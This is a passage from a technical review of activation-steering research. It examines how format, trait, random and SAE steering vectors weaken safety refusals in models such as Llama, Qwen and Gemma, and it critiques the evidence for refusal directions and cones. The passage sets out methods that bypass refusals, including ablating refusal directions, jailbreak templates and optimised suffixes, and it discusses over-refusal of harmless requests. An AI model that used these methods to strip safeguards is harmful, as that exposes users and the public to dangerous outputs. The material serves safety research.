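To test whether steering makes harmful requests look harmless, the researchers first trained a linear classifier on the activations of unsteered models. It separated harmful from harmless prompts accurately in every layer they examined. The activations therefore contain the information needed for a harmfulness score, although the model may not use that information to decide whether to refuse.

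They then used t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data, to map layer 30 activations in two dimensions, and drew a straight line to separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Compliance steering put 60.8% of harmful prompts on the harmless side, and JSON steering put 58.2% there.

This is weak evidence because t-SNE distorts larger distances and does not preserve directions, although it is designed to keep neighbouring points together. A straight line on the map need not match any flat boundary in the original space, so crossing it does not show that ⟨w, h⟩ has fallen. Steered activations may also form a group unlike the activations from either kind of ordinary prompt. That group would still appear somewhere on the map, and a share not far above half could fall on the harmless side without resembling activations from harmless requests.

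The share of points each vector moved across the line also doesn't match the rate of harmful answers. The two shares were nearly the same, yet compliance steering produced almost twice as many harmful answers as JSON steering in Llama 3. Both shares are well above every harmful compliance rate in the direct tests, so many prompts that crossed the line must still have led to refusals or other harmless answers.

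The causal order is also unclear because the layer is so late. Llama 2 and Llama 3 have 32 layers each, so by layer 30 the activation largely reflects what the model is about to write. Even if JSON steering had changed only the opening token, activations at this layer could still have moved away from those that precede a refusal. A much better test of the overlap explanation would use an earlier layer and the full activation space, and would measure the size of c⟨w, u⟩.

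### Two missing controls

The February 2026 preprint of *Steering Externalities* does not test random vectors of the same length or a prompt that simply asks for JSON, so its results cannot show that the JSON direction itself caused the lost refusals.

The JSON vector's 11.5% in Llama 2 falls within the 1% to 13% range that Korznikov and colleagues reported for random vectors, while its 20% in Llama 3 is above that range. The comparison is rough because the models, requests, judges and steering strengths all differed. A proper control would replace u with random directions in the same layer, each scaled to match the JSON vector's length on the same prompt. If the random directions prevented as many refusals, general disturbance would be enough to explain the result.

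Asking for JSON in the prompt would be an unusually close control, because the vector is the average effect of that instruction. If the instruction alone produced as many harmful answers, the cause would be the format and have little to do with steering. If it produced far fewer, steering along u must do something that the request doesn't. A request for JSON changes the whole activation, and some of that change may help the model fit a refusal into the format.

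Testing vectors for other formats could help to separate overlap from competition. A refusal can keep its usual wording in capital letters or in under 50 words, so vectors for these formats should not displace it. If they weakened refusal as much as the JSON vector does, competition between openings could not be the main cause. The competition explanation would be much stronger if only formats with their own characteristic openings weakened refusal that much.

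### Harmless formats in fine-tuning

*What Is in Your Safe Data?* (He et al., 2024) had already linked certain formats to lost safety in fine-tuning. It found that lists and mathematics questions were over-represented among the harmless training examples that weaken safety. Like JSON, these formats contain nothing harmful.

The finding fits the competition explanation. A list often begins with a number or a bullet, and an answer to a mathematics question usually goes straight into the working. Training on many such answers makes those openings more likely and other openings, including refusals, less likely. In Qi and colleagues' summarising experiments, protecting the first few tokens prevented most of the loss of refusal, which also fits this explanation. But lists and mathematics answers also tend to be direct and complete, and a model might learn to answer that way rather than learn the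 openings.

Preference training can also move probability to unintended answers. According to *Steering Externalities*, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that direct preference optimisation can widen the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer while making both less likely. The lost probability goes to other answers, which in the worst cases meant the opposite of the preferred one. This could weaken safety even when the training was meant to make the model refuse unsafe prompts.

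These parallels make competition more plausible for JSON steering but don't establish it. Fine-tuning can change every layer and fits the weights to many examples, while the JSON vector is applied at one layer and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Steering against over-refusal

The compliance vector suppressed both necessary and unnecessary refusals. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested whether more careful steering can reduce only over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. Their example is a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play.

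They steered four chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B) with five methods:

- a difference-in-means vector;
- the weights of a linear classifier;
- a vector trained to make the desired answers more likely;
- a vector trained for both classification and the desired answers;
- partial orthogonalisation, which removes part of a true-refusal vector from an over-refusal vector and then ablates the result.

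In their main experiments, Goyal and Daumé tried to protect necessary refusals. For the first four methods, the examples of desired behaviour included refusals of harmful requests. They also chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless-but-suspicious requests and compliance with harmful ones. This criterion is almost the opposite of the one used to choose the compliance vector's strength.

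They then tested three kinds of specificity, meaning the absence of unwanted changes. General specificity covers fluency, knowledge and arithmetic. Control specificity covers ordinary harmful requests from the same source as the training examples. Robust specificity covers harmful requests under attack, which they tested by combining 100 requests with 25 existing attack prompts. For both kinds of harmful request, the safety score is one minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content. The table shows the unsteered scores and the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points.

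| Model | Ordinary requests, unsteered | Change | Under attack, unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

In the main test, steered models answered 4 to 32 percentage points more of the harmless requests that look suspicious. Knowledge and arithmetic scores mostly held steady, apart from a large drop in Qwen with one method. A developer who ran only these tests and the ordinary harmful requests would usually have seen little wrong. But under attack, every method lowered every model's safety score.

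The contrast is partly due to different starting points. When a model refuses nearly all harmful requests, most of them are far from the point where it would start to comply, so modest steering changes few answers. Under attack, Llama-3.1-8B already failed almost half the time without steering, so many more requests were probably near that point.

But a push of equal size on all requests would not produce these numbers. Difference-in-means steering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 97% to 93% on ordinary requests and from 55% to 27% under attack. If we treat the scores as refusal rates and assume that refusal margins are normally distributed with the same spread in both tests, the first drop corresponds to a push of about 0.4 standard deviations and the second to about 0.74. Gemma's score rose slightly on ordinary requests but fell under attack.

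Goyal and Daumé attribute the weaker refusal to attacks that disguise harmful requests. They plotted the two main directions of variation in layer 20 and found that harmful requests with attack prompts lay close to harmless requests. If so, steering that increases compliance with harmless requests would also increase compliance with disguised harmful ones. The plot is more informative than a t-SNE map because its axes are real directions in activation space, but the two groups could still be separated along a direction it doesn't show.

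The tuning probably contributed as well. Goyal and Daumé rejected candidate settings that failed on ordinary harmful requests, but they did not screen the settings against requests under attack. Adding refusals to the training examples made little difference, since vectors made without them gave much the same results.

A second experiment suggests the problem extends beyond refusal. Goyal and Daumé steered the same models to trust the text in a prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Without any such text, accuracy changed by at most 7 points, but with a misleading passage on a related subject, it fell by 10 to 25 points. Safety training is unlikely to have caused this drop. But a tendency to trust the prompt naturally extends to misleading prompts, so this result is also closer to direct opposition than to interference from an unrelated vector.

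Partial orthogonalisation is the most relevant of the five methods for the geometry of refusal. With f for the over-refusal vector and t̂ for the true-refusal vector scaled to length one, it computes

w = f − λ(t̂ · f) t̂

If λ is 1, w is exactly perpendicular to the true-refusal vector, and smaller values remove only part of the overlap. Ablating w kept safety on ordinary harmful requests within 3 points of its original level or improved it, but safety under attack still fell by 9 to 25 points. Aravindan and colleagues similarly found that projecting the refusal direction out of vectors for two attitudes did not fully restore safety in Qwen2.5-7B. Reducing a vector's overlap with one refusal direction can therefore leave much of its effect on refusal intact.

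## What cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicts

For trait vectors, a common kind of steering vector, cosine similarity with the refusal direction is a very good guide to the damage to safety, even if removing that direction restores only part of the model's safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that this similarity accounts for most of the differences in how trait vectors affect safety. A likely reason is that the texts used to build these vectors differ in willingness to comply as well as in the intended trait, so the vectors contain refusal content.

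### How a trait vector picks up refusal

If the two sets of texts behind a difference-in-means vector differ by Δt in the intended trait and by Δc in willingness to comply, the vector is roughly

v = Δt u + Δc k

where u is the direction for the trait and k the direction for compliance. Collecting more texts of the same kind makes the estimate of v more precise but leaves Δc as large as before. Only balancing the two sets would shrink it.

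Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a confound of this kind. They built vectors for ten concepts from two datasets of equal size. One had a natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the examples in the other came from a single group of related topics. With the skewed data, the vectors' cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, and their steering score, which combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic direction raised it to 0.583. The experiment shows that an incidental difference can make up most of a vector, though it didn't measure refusal.

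The answers used to build a vector can also introduce a confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) builds a vector by contrasting a model's successes and failures on questions whose correct answer is "contradiction". When the model failed, it nearly always answered "entailment", so the vector was bound to capture a preference for one label over the other, regardless of what it captured about reasoning. A trait vector could similarly capture a preference for going along with the user.

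### Nine traits in six models

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich built vectors for nine traits: sycophancy, self-awareness, openness, hallucination, survival instinct, corrigibility, preference for immediate reward, coordination with other AIs and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B-it and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

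Each vector came from multiple-choice questions. The researchers ran every question once with the answer that shows the trait and once with the opposite answer, then averaged the difference between the activations at the answer letter. The two prompts were otherwise identical, so they had the same topic and length, but the answers could still differ in how agreeable or objectionable they were.

The researchers steered one layer of each model, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, both unmodified and inside two simple attack templates, prefix injection and refusal suppression. Without the templates, steering usually changed the harmful compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, some vectors raised the rate by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

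Vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness had negative cosine similarity with the refusal direction and made harmful answers more common. Vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and coordinating with other AIs had positive cosine similarity and made harmful answers less common. The last result surprised the researchers, who concluded that the cause is geometric rather than semantic.

The contrasting answers are a likely source of this geometry. A sycophantic answer goes along with the user. A chat model has probably learned to reject answers that oppose a minority's rights, so their activations may resemble those of harmful requests, which would make the cosine positive. The same could be true of answers in which an AI agrees to coordinate with other AIs. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it predicts that the cosines would shrink if both answers to each question were equally acceptable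 to the model.

The vectors that reinforced refusal did not improve the models' judgement. In the Qwen models, steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while steering towards self-awareness reduced them. Both vectors seem to have moved the models along a general scale from compliance to refusal.

### What the regression measures

To relate overlap to safety, the researchers calculated how fast the harmful compliance rate C changes with the multiplier m, and fitted a straight line for each model:

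s = (C(1.5) − C(−1.5)) / 3

s = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r̂) + error

A negative γ₁ means vectors pointing away from refusal raise harmful compliance. In Qwen 7B under prefix injection, γ₁ was −125, so two vectors whose cosines differ by 0.1 should differ in s by about 12.5 percentage points per unit of m. The table gives γ₁, with R² (the share of the variation in s that the line explains) in brackets.

| Model | No attack | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
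|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −22 (0.66) | 1 (0.02) | −32 (0.88) |
| Qwen 7B | −27 (0.92) | −125 (0.85) | −66 (0.88) |
| Qwen 14B | −20 (0.61) | −181 (0.91) | −154 (0.98) |
| Qwen 32B | −29 (0.84) | −193 (0.88) | −242 (0.91) |
| Llama 2 7B | −18 (0.90) | −37 (0.87) | −54 (0.94) |
| Gemma 7B | −52 (0.85) | −82 (0.87) | −39 (0.64) |

The relationship is statistically significant in 17 of the 18 cases. The exception is Qwen 3B under prefix injection, where steering changed the compliance rate by only 1.4 points on average, leaving little variation to explain. The same model shows a clear relationship in the other two settings, so this exception is not evidence that small models work differently.

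Each line is fitted to very few points. The correlation of 0.15 and p-value of 0.696 for the exceptional case are consistent with a sample of nine, one point per trait. With nine points, a correlation of −0.92 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.66 to −0.98. The cosines also fall into two groups, one negative and one positive, so a high R² may mainly reflect the difference between the groups rather than a precise relationship within them. The six models provide less evidence than six independent tests would, because all six were tested on the same nine traits and questions.

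The measure s also leaves out any change that is the same at m = 1.5 and m = −1.5, because it cancels in the subtraction. A vector that raised harmful compliance by 20 points in both directions would have an s of zero. The regression therefore tests how well the cosine predicts the part of the effect that depends on the vector's sign, and it excludes much of what general disturbance would cause.

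In the six models of the regression, reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. This did not happen in Llama-3.1-8B, which Li and Kasneci steered with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. Under an automated attack called AutoDAN, harmful compliance rose by an average of 30 points at m = 1.5 and 24 points at m = −1.5. Under refusal suppression, it rose by 37 and 13 points. If overlap with the refusal direction were the only cause, one sign of m should have lowered compliance, or barely changed it if the rate was already near zero.

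This experiment compares adding the vectors with subtracting them, which *The Rogue Scalpel* did not do. It uses the same model, but with trait vectors instead of random ones. The results suggest that general disturbance contributes to lost refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, at least under attack. Without an attack, only the positive direction increased harmful compliance, by 24 points.

Cosine similarity with the refusal direction also cannot explain why a vector's effect varies between attacks, because the cosine stays the same. In Qwen 7B, a vector for short answers raised harmful compliance by 8 points on average over seven test settings, but the change ranged from −21 points under one attack to +26 under another.

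### Whether larger models are more sensitive

The Munich researchers interpret the steeper slopes in larger models as greater sensitivity to overlap with refusal, but longer trait vectors could also explain them. The push along the refusal direction, m (r̂ · v), grows with both the vector's length and its cosine, but the regression includes only the cosine. Because the researchers did not scale the vectors to a common length, a model with longer vectors would have a steeper slope even if it were no more sensitive. The concern is realistic because Li and Kasneci halved the usual multiplier when training their correction for Qwen 14B, to allow for the larger activations at its steered layer. Longer vectors would not matter if the activations grew in proportion, since later components rescale their input. Dividing r̂ · v by the typical activation length, and using the result in place of the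 cosine, would separate the two explanations.

Neither longer vectors nor greater sensitivity explains the slopes without an attack well. In the Qwen models these slopes are −22, −27, −20 and −29, with no steady trend, even though the vectors were the same as in the other settings. Either explanation predicts that they should have steepened too, unless the larger models also had wider refusal margins on ordinary requests. The steepening under attack probably depends on how many requests the attack brings close to the point where the model would start to comply, and that number may vary with model size.

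### Why removing the refusal component does so little

To test whether the refusal component causes the change in safety or is only correlated with it, the researchers removed that component from each vector before steering, leaving only the perpendicular part, v⊥.

Averaged over the three settings, this reduced the size of the safety changes by 11% in Qwen 3B, 15% in Gemma, 19% to 20% in the larger Qwen models and 25% in Llama 2. For example, the average change in Qwen 14B under prefix injection fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Li and Kasneci later found that removing the refusal direction had a similarly weak effect in two of three models. It eliminated 13% of the average rise in harmful compliance in Qwen 7B and 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, but 45% in Qwen 14B.

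A strong correlation is compatible with a weak remedy because they measure different things. R² describes how well the cosine ranks and spaces the vectors. The remedy depends on how much of each vector's effect passes through the component along r̂. For a small push, let g be the direction in activation space to which the model's later decision to refuse is most sensitive. The effect of v on that decision is then proportional to

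g · v = (g · r̂)(r̂ · v) + g · v⊥

Removing the refusal component deletes the first term and leaves the second. Suppose the second term is four times the first in every trait vector. The cosine would still predict the effect perfectly across vectors of equal length, but removing the component would eliminate only a fifth of the effect.

Confounded contrasts could easily produce this pattern. Answers that differ in willingness to comply probably differ along several directions, and a larger difference in willingness would increase the differences along all of them. The cosine with r̂ would then indicate how much compliance content a vector has, even if most of that content lies outside r̂. Xenos and colleagues, by contrast, restored the full score by subtracting one direction, because they had planted a confound along a direction they knew. Li and Kasneci restored most of the lost safety by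 removing a direction learned separately for each vector, which also suggests that r̂ captures only part of the harmful content.

Later layers can also recreate the component along the refusal direction r̂ that the researchers removed. The subtraction makes the added vector perpendicular to r̂ at the steered layer, but the attention and feed-forward components after it respond to the rest of the vector, and their outputs may point along r̂ or against it. The Munich researchers suggest both this explanation and the possibility that there are several refusal directions, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

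A reduction of 11% to 25% is still large for the amount removed. If vectors with no overlap with the refusal direction have little effect, the typical cosine is about 0.07 to 0.17. This rough estimate comes from dividing the average safety change by the fitted slope, since the nonzero multipliers average 1 in size. A component with a cosine of 0.1 holds only 1% of a vector's squared length, so the refusal component does far more damage for its size than the rest of the vector. The percentages may understate its role, because some requests change outcome under almost any small disturbance, and these changes add to the average both before and after the removal. A control that removed an equally large component along another direction would make the causal claim much stronger.

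### How whitening changes the cosine

Every cosine discussed so far treats all directions in activation space alike, although a shift of one unit means less where ordinary texts already differ by ten. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, it replaces the ordinary product v · r with

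vᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Suppose that activations within each group of requests have a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. Take v = (3, 1) as a trait vector and r = (3, −1) as the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests. Their ordinary cosine is

(9 − 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are perpendicular, so the whitened cosine is 0.

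Whitening can also reveal an overlap that the ordinary cosine misses. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular before whitening. Dividing by the same standard deviations, 3 and 1, turns them into (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), whose cosine is −0.8. A steering vector that seems unrelated to refusal by ordinary cosine could therefore strongly oppose it after whitening.

Which cosine is more useful depends on how the model detects harm, and a trained model may not use either of the two tests considered here. If both groups of requests have the covariance Σ and roughly normal distributions, the best linear test for telling them apart scores an activation by its dot product with Σ⁻¹r. In the first example, Σ⁻¹r is (1/3, −1), so adding v changes the score by 1/3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0, as the whitened cosine predicts. If the model instead uses the dot product with r itself, adding v changes the score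 by 8, as the ordinary cosine of 0.8 would suggest.

### The choice of inner product

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a different correction in 2023, the causal inner product. It aims to make two concepts perpendicular when either can change without the other, which ordinary cosines don't guarantee. The covariance in their formula comes from the tokens' output vectors rather than from the activations. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, write it as

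⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ_out⁻¹ b

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that an inner product near zero is usually taken to mean that two concepts are approximately separable, and a larger value to suggest that some association remains.

This formula does not apply directly to steering vectors, because they are differences between activations, not between output vectors, and the two kinds of vector transform in opposite ways. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) whitens activations by multiplying by the square root of Σ_out instead of dividing by it. If the output vectors in the first example had the same standard deviations of 3 and 1, v and r would become (9, 1) and (9, −1), with a cosine of 80/82, or 0.98. The same two vectors can therefore have a cosine of 0, 0.8 or 0.98, depending on the inner product.

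*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the output probabilities stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates in the activations, provided that the output vectors change to match. Such a change can give two activation vectors almost any cosine, so the model's predictions cannot settle whether the ordinary or the causal inner product is right. Models such as Llama and Qwen use ordinary length to rescale the residual stream before each component, which is some reason to keep the ordinary cosine for steering in the middle layers. The case for the causal inner product is weaker there because, as *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, it comes from fixed output vectors rather than from activations that depend on the input.

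The causal inner product should also be used with caution. Acharya and colleagues used it to align concepts across languages in 17 models and compared it with a version that kept the same variances but assigned them to random directions. The real version beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases and the randomised one in 51.0%, so the covariance's directions seem to have added nothing. A study that reports whitened cosines with refusal should include the same control.

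These ambiguities matter less for the regression than for interpreting a single cosine. The ordinary cosine predicted the safety effects of the nine traits well, whichever geometry is correct, but a cosine of 0.02 cannot by itself show that a vector is unrelated to refusal.

### Large cosines in one study and near-zero cosines in another

The seven most harmful SAE features that Korznikov and colleagues tested had cosines with the refusal direction between −0.022 and 0.024. These near-zero values need not contradict the regression, because the two studies cover very different ranges of overlap. The typical trait vector has an estimated cosine of around 0.1. On the steepest line for Llama 2, moving from one end of the SAE features' range to the other makes a difference of only about 2.5 percentage points per unit of m. Each of these features broke at least 25 of 100 refusals, so such a small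 effect would not be visible among them. The comparison is approximate because Korznikov and colleagues scaled their vectors to the size of the activations, whereas the trait vectors kept their natural lengths.

The ranges differ because the vectors come from different sources. If contrasting answers differ in willingness to comply, the vector computed from them will include that difference. A random vector has no such source of overlap with refusal. An SAE feature could overlap if the model stores it in a direction opposite to refusal, but there is no reason to expect this of most features.

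The two studies may therefore describe different mechanisms. Trait vectors seem to act largely through their own compliance content, and their effects mostly reverse when the vector is reversed. Random vectors and most SAE features must act in some other way, such as by disturbing the model generally or by overlapping with directions that the ordinary cosine does not measure. Both mechanisms could operate in one vector, which would explain why trait vectors weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusals under attack whether they were added or subtracted.

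A steering vector with no component along the refusal direction at layer 19 could still cause later layers to write one by layer 25. Researchers could check this by running the model on the same harmful request with and without steering, subtracting the unsteered activations from the steered ones at each later layer, and projecting the difference onto that layer's refusal direction. If the projection were consistently negative for harmful SAE features but not for harmless ones of the same length, the harmful features would be suppressing the usual refusal signal, despite their near-zero cosines with the refusal direction at the steered layer.

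## How many directions control refusal

A steering vector perpendicular to the best-known refusal direction can still weaken refusal if other directions also control it. The number of such directions matters to developers because removing one from a steering vector would leave the others in place.

### Refusal cones

The difference-in-means method gives one vector for each layer and token position, so it can't show whether other directions would work as well. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore trained directions so that adding one makes a model refuse harmless requests and ablating it makes the model answer harmful ones, with a penalty for changing ordinary harmless answers. Ablating the trained directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating difference-in-means vectors, but reduced TruthfulQA scores about 40% less. Part of that reduction therefore comes from the choice of vector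 rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

The researchers then searched for whole regions of such directions. Any N perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N of length one define a cone:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

Every direction in a refusal cone controls refusal. Each is a combination of basis vectors (b₁, b₂ and so on) with no negative coefficients, because −b₁ would weaken refusal where b₁ strengthens it. The researchers drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

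As the cones grew in dimension, more of the directions sampled from them suppressed refusal poorly, and this happened at lower dimensions in the smaller Qwen models. Wider models may have more room for perpendicular directions that suppress refusal.

The search was also biased toward other ways of reproducing the effect of the known refusal direction, because its target replies came from models in which that direction had been ablated or added. The figure of five is therefore not a count of refusal mechanisms or an upper limit on their number.

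### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

Ablating a direction leaves perpendicular ones untouched in the same layer, but a component in a later layer may write along one direction only when it detects the other. Wollschläger and colleagues observed such an effect. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector and measured both directions' cosines with the activations of 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. For two directions r and s, representational independence therefore requires that

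cos(h, r) = cos(h₋ₛ, r) and cos(h, s) = cos(h₋ᵣ, s) in every layer

where h₋ₛ is the activation when s has been ablated in all layers so far, and h₋ᵣ is the same for r.

The researchers added a penalty for breaking these equations and searched for one direction after another, each independent of all the earlier ones. They found several that suppressed refusal much better than random vectors did, but later ones were less effective. The model may have only a few independent directions, or the added constraints may make good ones harder to find. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating several together worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means vector. Combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain.

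Ablating a direction can weaken refusal even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction. To check, the researchers optimised text suffixes to suppress the first independent direction. The suffixes greatly reduced its presence in the activations and led to harmful answers 36% of the time, so prompts can suppress at least this direction.

Representational independence is tested by ablating directions, but the interference problem involves adding them. Two directions could pass this test and still interact when a steering vector pushes an activation far outside its normal range.

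A few extra directions would also do little to explain why random vectors break refusals. Even with 100 extra directions, the refusal margin would have to be small for random vectors to have this effect. Extra directions could matter more for the harmful SAE features in *The Rogue Scalpel*, but nobody has reported the cosines between those features and these directions.

### One dimension or several

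Wang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that one dimension is enough to control safety refusals. They call a behaviour t-dimensional if control improves as the number of steering directions increases to t, after which control levels off. This pattern must hold both for adding the directions and for ablating them, and a reply counts as a success only if it is coherent.

Researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with one, two, three and five directions, using 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. A single direction controlled refusal nearly as well as larger sets did. Several methods of finding a single direction worked, which the researchers take as evidence that multiple refusal directions exist.

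That support is weaker in Llama than in Qwen. The two methods that worked in Llama were K-means and singular value decomposition without centring, and both can return roughly the ordinary difference in means. K-means returns exactly that vector when there is a single cluster, and singular value decomposition without centring tends to return nearly the same vector when the average difference is large. The third method, principal component analysis, subtracts the average difference first and so can find a truly different direction, but it gave effective control only in Qwen.

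The two papers are compatible because Wang and colleagues count how many directions are needed at once, while Wollschläger and colleagues count how many alternatives would each work. For example, suppose activations are two-dimensional, with harmful requests at (1, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0), and the model refuses when the score x + y is above 1.5. Ablating the x-axis lowers a harmful request's score from 2 to 1, so the model complies. It also complies if the y-axis or any direction between the two is ablated. Adding a vector of length 2 along any of these directions makes the model refuse harmless requests. The quarter-plane between the positive axes is therefore a refusal cone, even though the model computes only one score and the difference in means, (1, 1), controls it completely.

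The example also suggests why larger cones work less well. If N perpendicular directions contribute equally to the score, ablating one removes only 1/N of it. For ablating one direction to stop refusal in a five-dimensional cone, the model would have to start complying after losing a fifth of its refusal signal. Even representationally independent directions could be inputs to one decision, so finding several doesn't show that a model has several separate ways of deciding to refuse.

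Refusals that the prompt explicitly demanded behaved differently from safety refusals. Wang and colleagues tried to suppress them using a second set of directions, built from refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions. Ablating five dimensions was not enough, as it had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent. The directions for safety refusals did not work well on these refusals either.

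The method may explain this failure. The researchers took the second set of activations at the end of finished replies, so the directions may represent text that contains a refusal rather than the decision to refuse. Ablating the directions also leaves the instruction to refuse in the prompt, so the model still has access to it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 types of refusal and related behaviour, including responses to unsafe, incomplete and impossible requests. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different types typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but several other types still had refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.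 A direction built from a mixture of all 11 types suppressed refusal broadly.

Steering with different directions may have similar effects because most of the directions came from subtracting the same average for harmless prompts. If two other averages, a and b, and the harmless average, c, are perpendicular and equal in length, then a − c and b − c have a cosine of 0.5, even though a and b have a cosine of 0. These directions would all push away from activations that normally lead to a helpful answer, which could cause refusal whatever the type.

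Different refusal directions may also affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared a direction for harmful requests with one for questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. The two were about 75 degrees apart in Gemma-2-9B. Adding the harmful-request direction to questions about the model raised the frequency of words about danger and harm from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused most of the questions. The test used only ten prompts, but the effect appeared in all of them.

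### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model could also stop refusing harmful requests because it no longer recognises harm, or because it recognises harm and answers anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that information about harmfulness and information about refusal are clearest at different token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly answered or refused it. At the last token of the full prompt, which includes the fixed tokens that end the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

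The difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests.

To separate the two effects, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

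The second result is ambiguous on its own, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word associated with refusing. Harmful requests resolve some of the ambiguity, because the unsteered model answered "Certainly" for them and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If that direction increased perceived harm, it should have made "Certainly" more likely. Instead, it seems to favour words of refusal, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledged when a reader questioned whether answering "No" counts as refusing.

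How far the two directions differ depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the directions were most closely aligned around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. The same general pattern appeared in five model families. A steering vector added in a middle layer could therefore weaken both signals, while one added in a later layer might affect only one. This may partly explain why random vectors broke more refusals in Llama's middle layer than deeper in the model.

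Attacks exploit the separation in different ways. In tests by Chua and colleagues, a role-play attack reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, a rewording attack did the reverse, and disguising requests as code reduced both. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) could still detect harmfulness in the activations of prompts translated into languages such as Turkish and Hindi, even under conditions where models often complied. These results make it plausible that a model can recognize a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it, though a model does not necessarily use every signal that researchers can detect in its activations.

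The same distinction could settle whether the JSON vector in *Steering Externalities* keeps the model from recognizing harmful requests or only displaces the usual opening of a refusal. Researchers could steer with the vector while asking the model whether each request could cause harm. If the model still answered correctly but no longer refused the requests, displacement would be the better explanation.

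### Refusal in models that reason in writing

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so refusal can also form during the reasoning. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, away from refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused without steering.

| Steering during the answer | Written reasoning | Harmful requests answered |
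|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% or 43% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The two figures in the second row come from refusal directions taken at the end of the instruction and at the end of the reasoning. The later rows use only the direction from the end of the instruction.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the original reasoning actively supports refusal, because removing it raised compliance from 39% to 70%. But they did not report a run that had neither steering nor reasoning. Without its reasoning, the model might have answered some of these requests even when it wasn't steered, in which case steering would account for less of the 70%.

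The last two rows are more informative. Steered reasoning had an effect even after steering stopped, so part of the change came from the text. Steering with the original reasoning produced 39%, and steered reasoning without further steering produced 48%. Even if the requests they worked on had no overlap, the total would have been 87%. Combining them produced 94%, so some requests needed both, provided the figures come from the same layer.

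Written reasoning could reduce interference or increase it. A vector applied only during the answer has to overcome the reasons for refusing that the model has already written, while one applied throughout can change those reasons before the answer begins. In the second case, the vector's cosine with the refusal direction at the end of the prompt would be a poor guide to its effect. The experiment covers one model and steers directly against refusal, so it can't show how often harmless vectors have this indirect effect.

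### Learning which part of a vector weakens refusal

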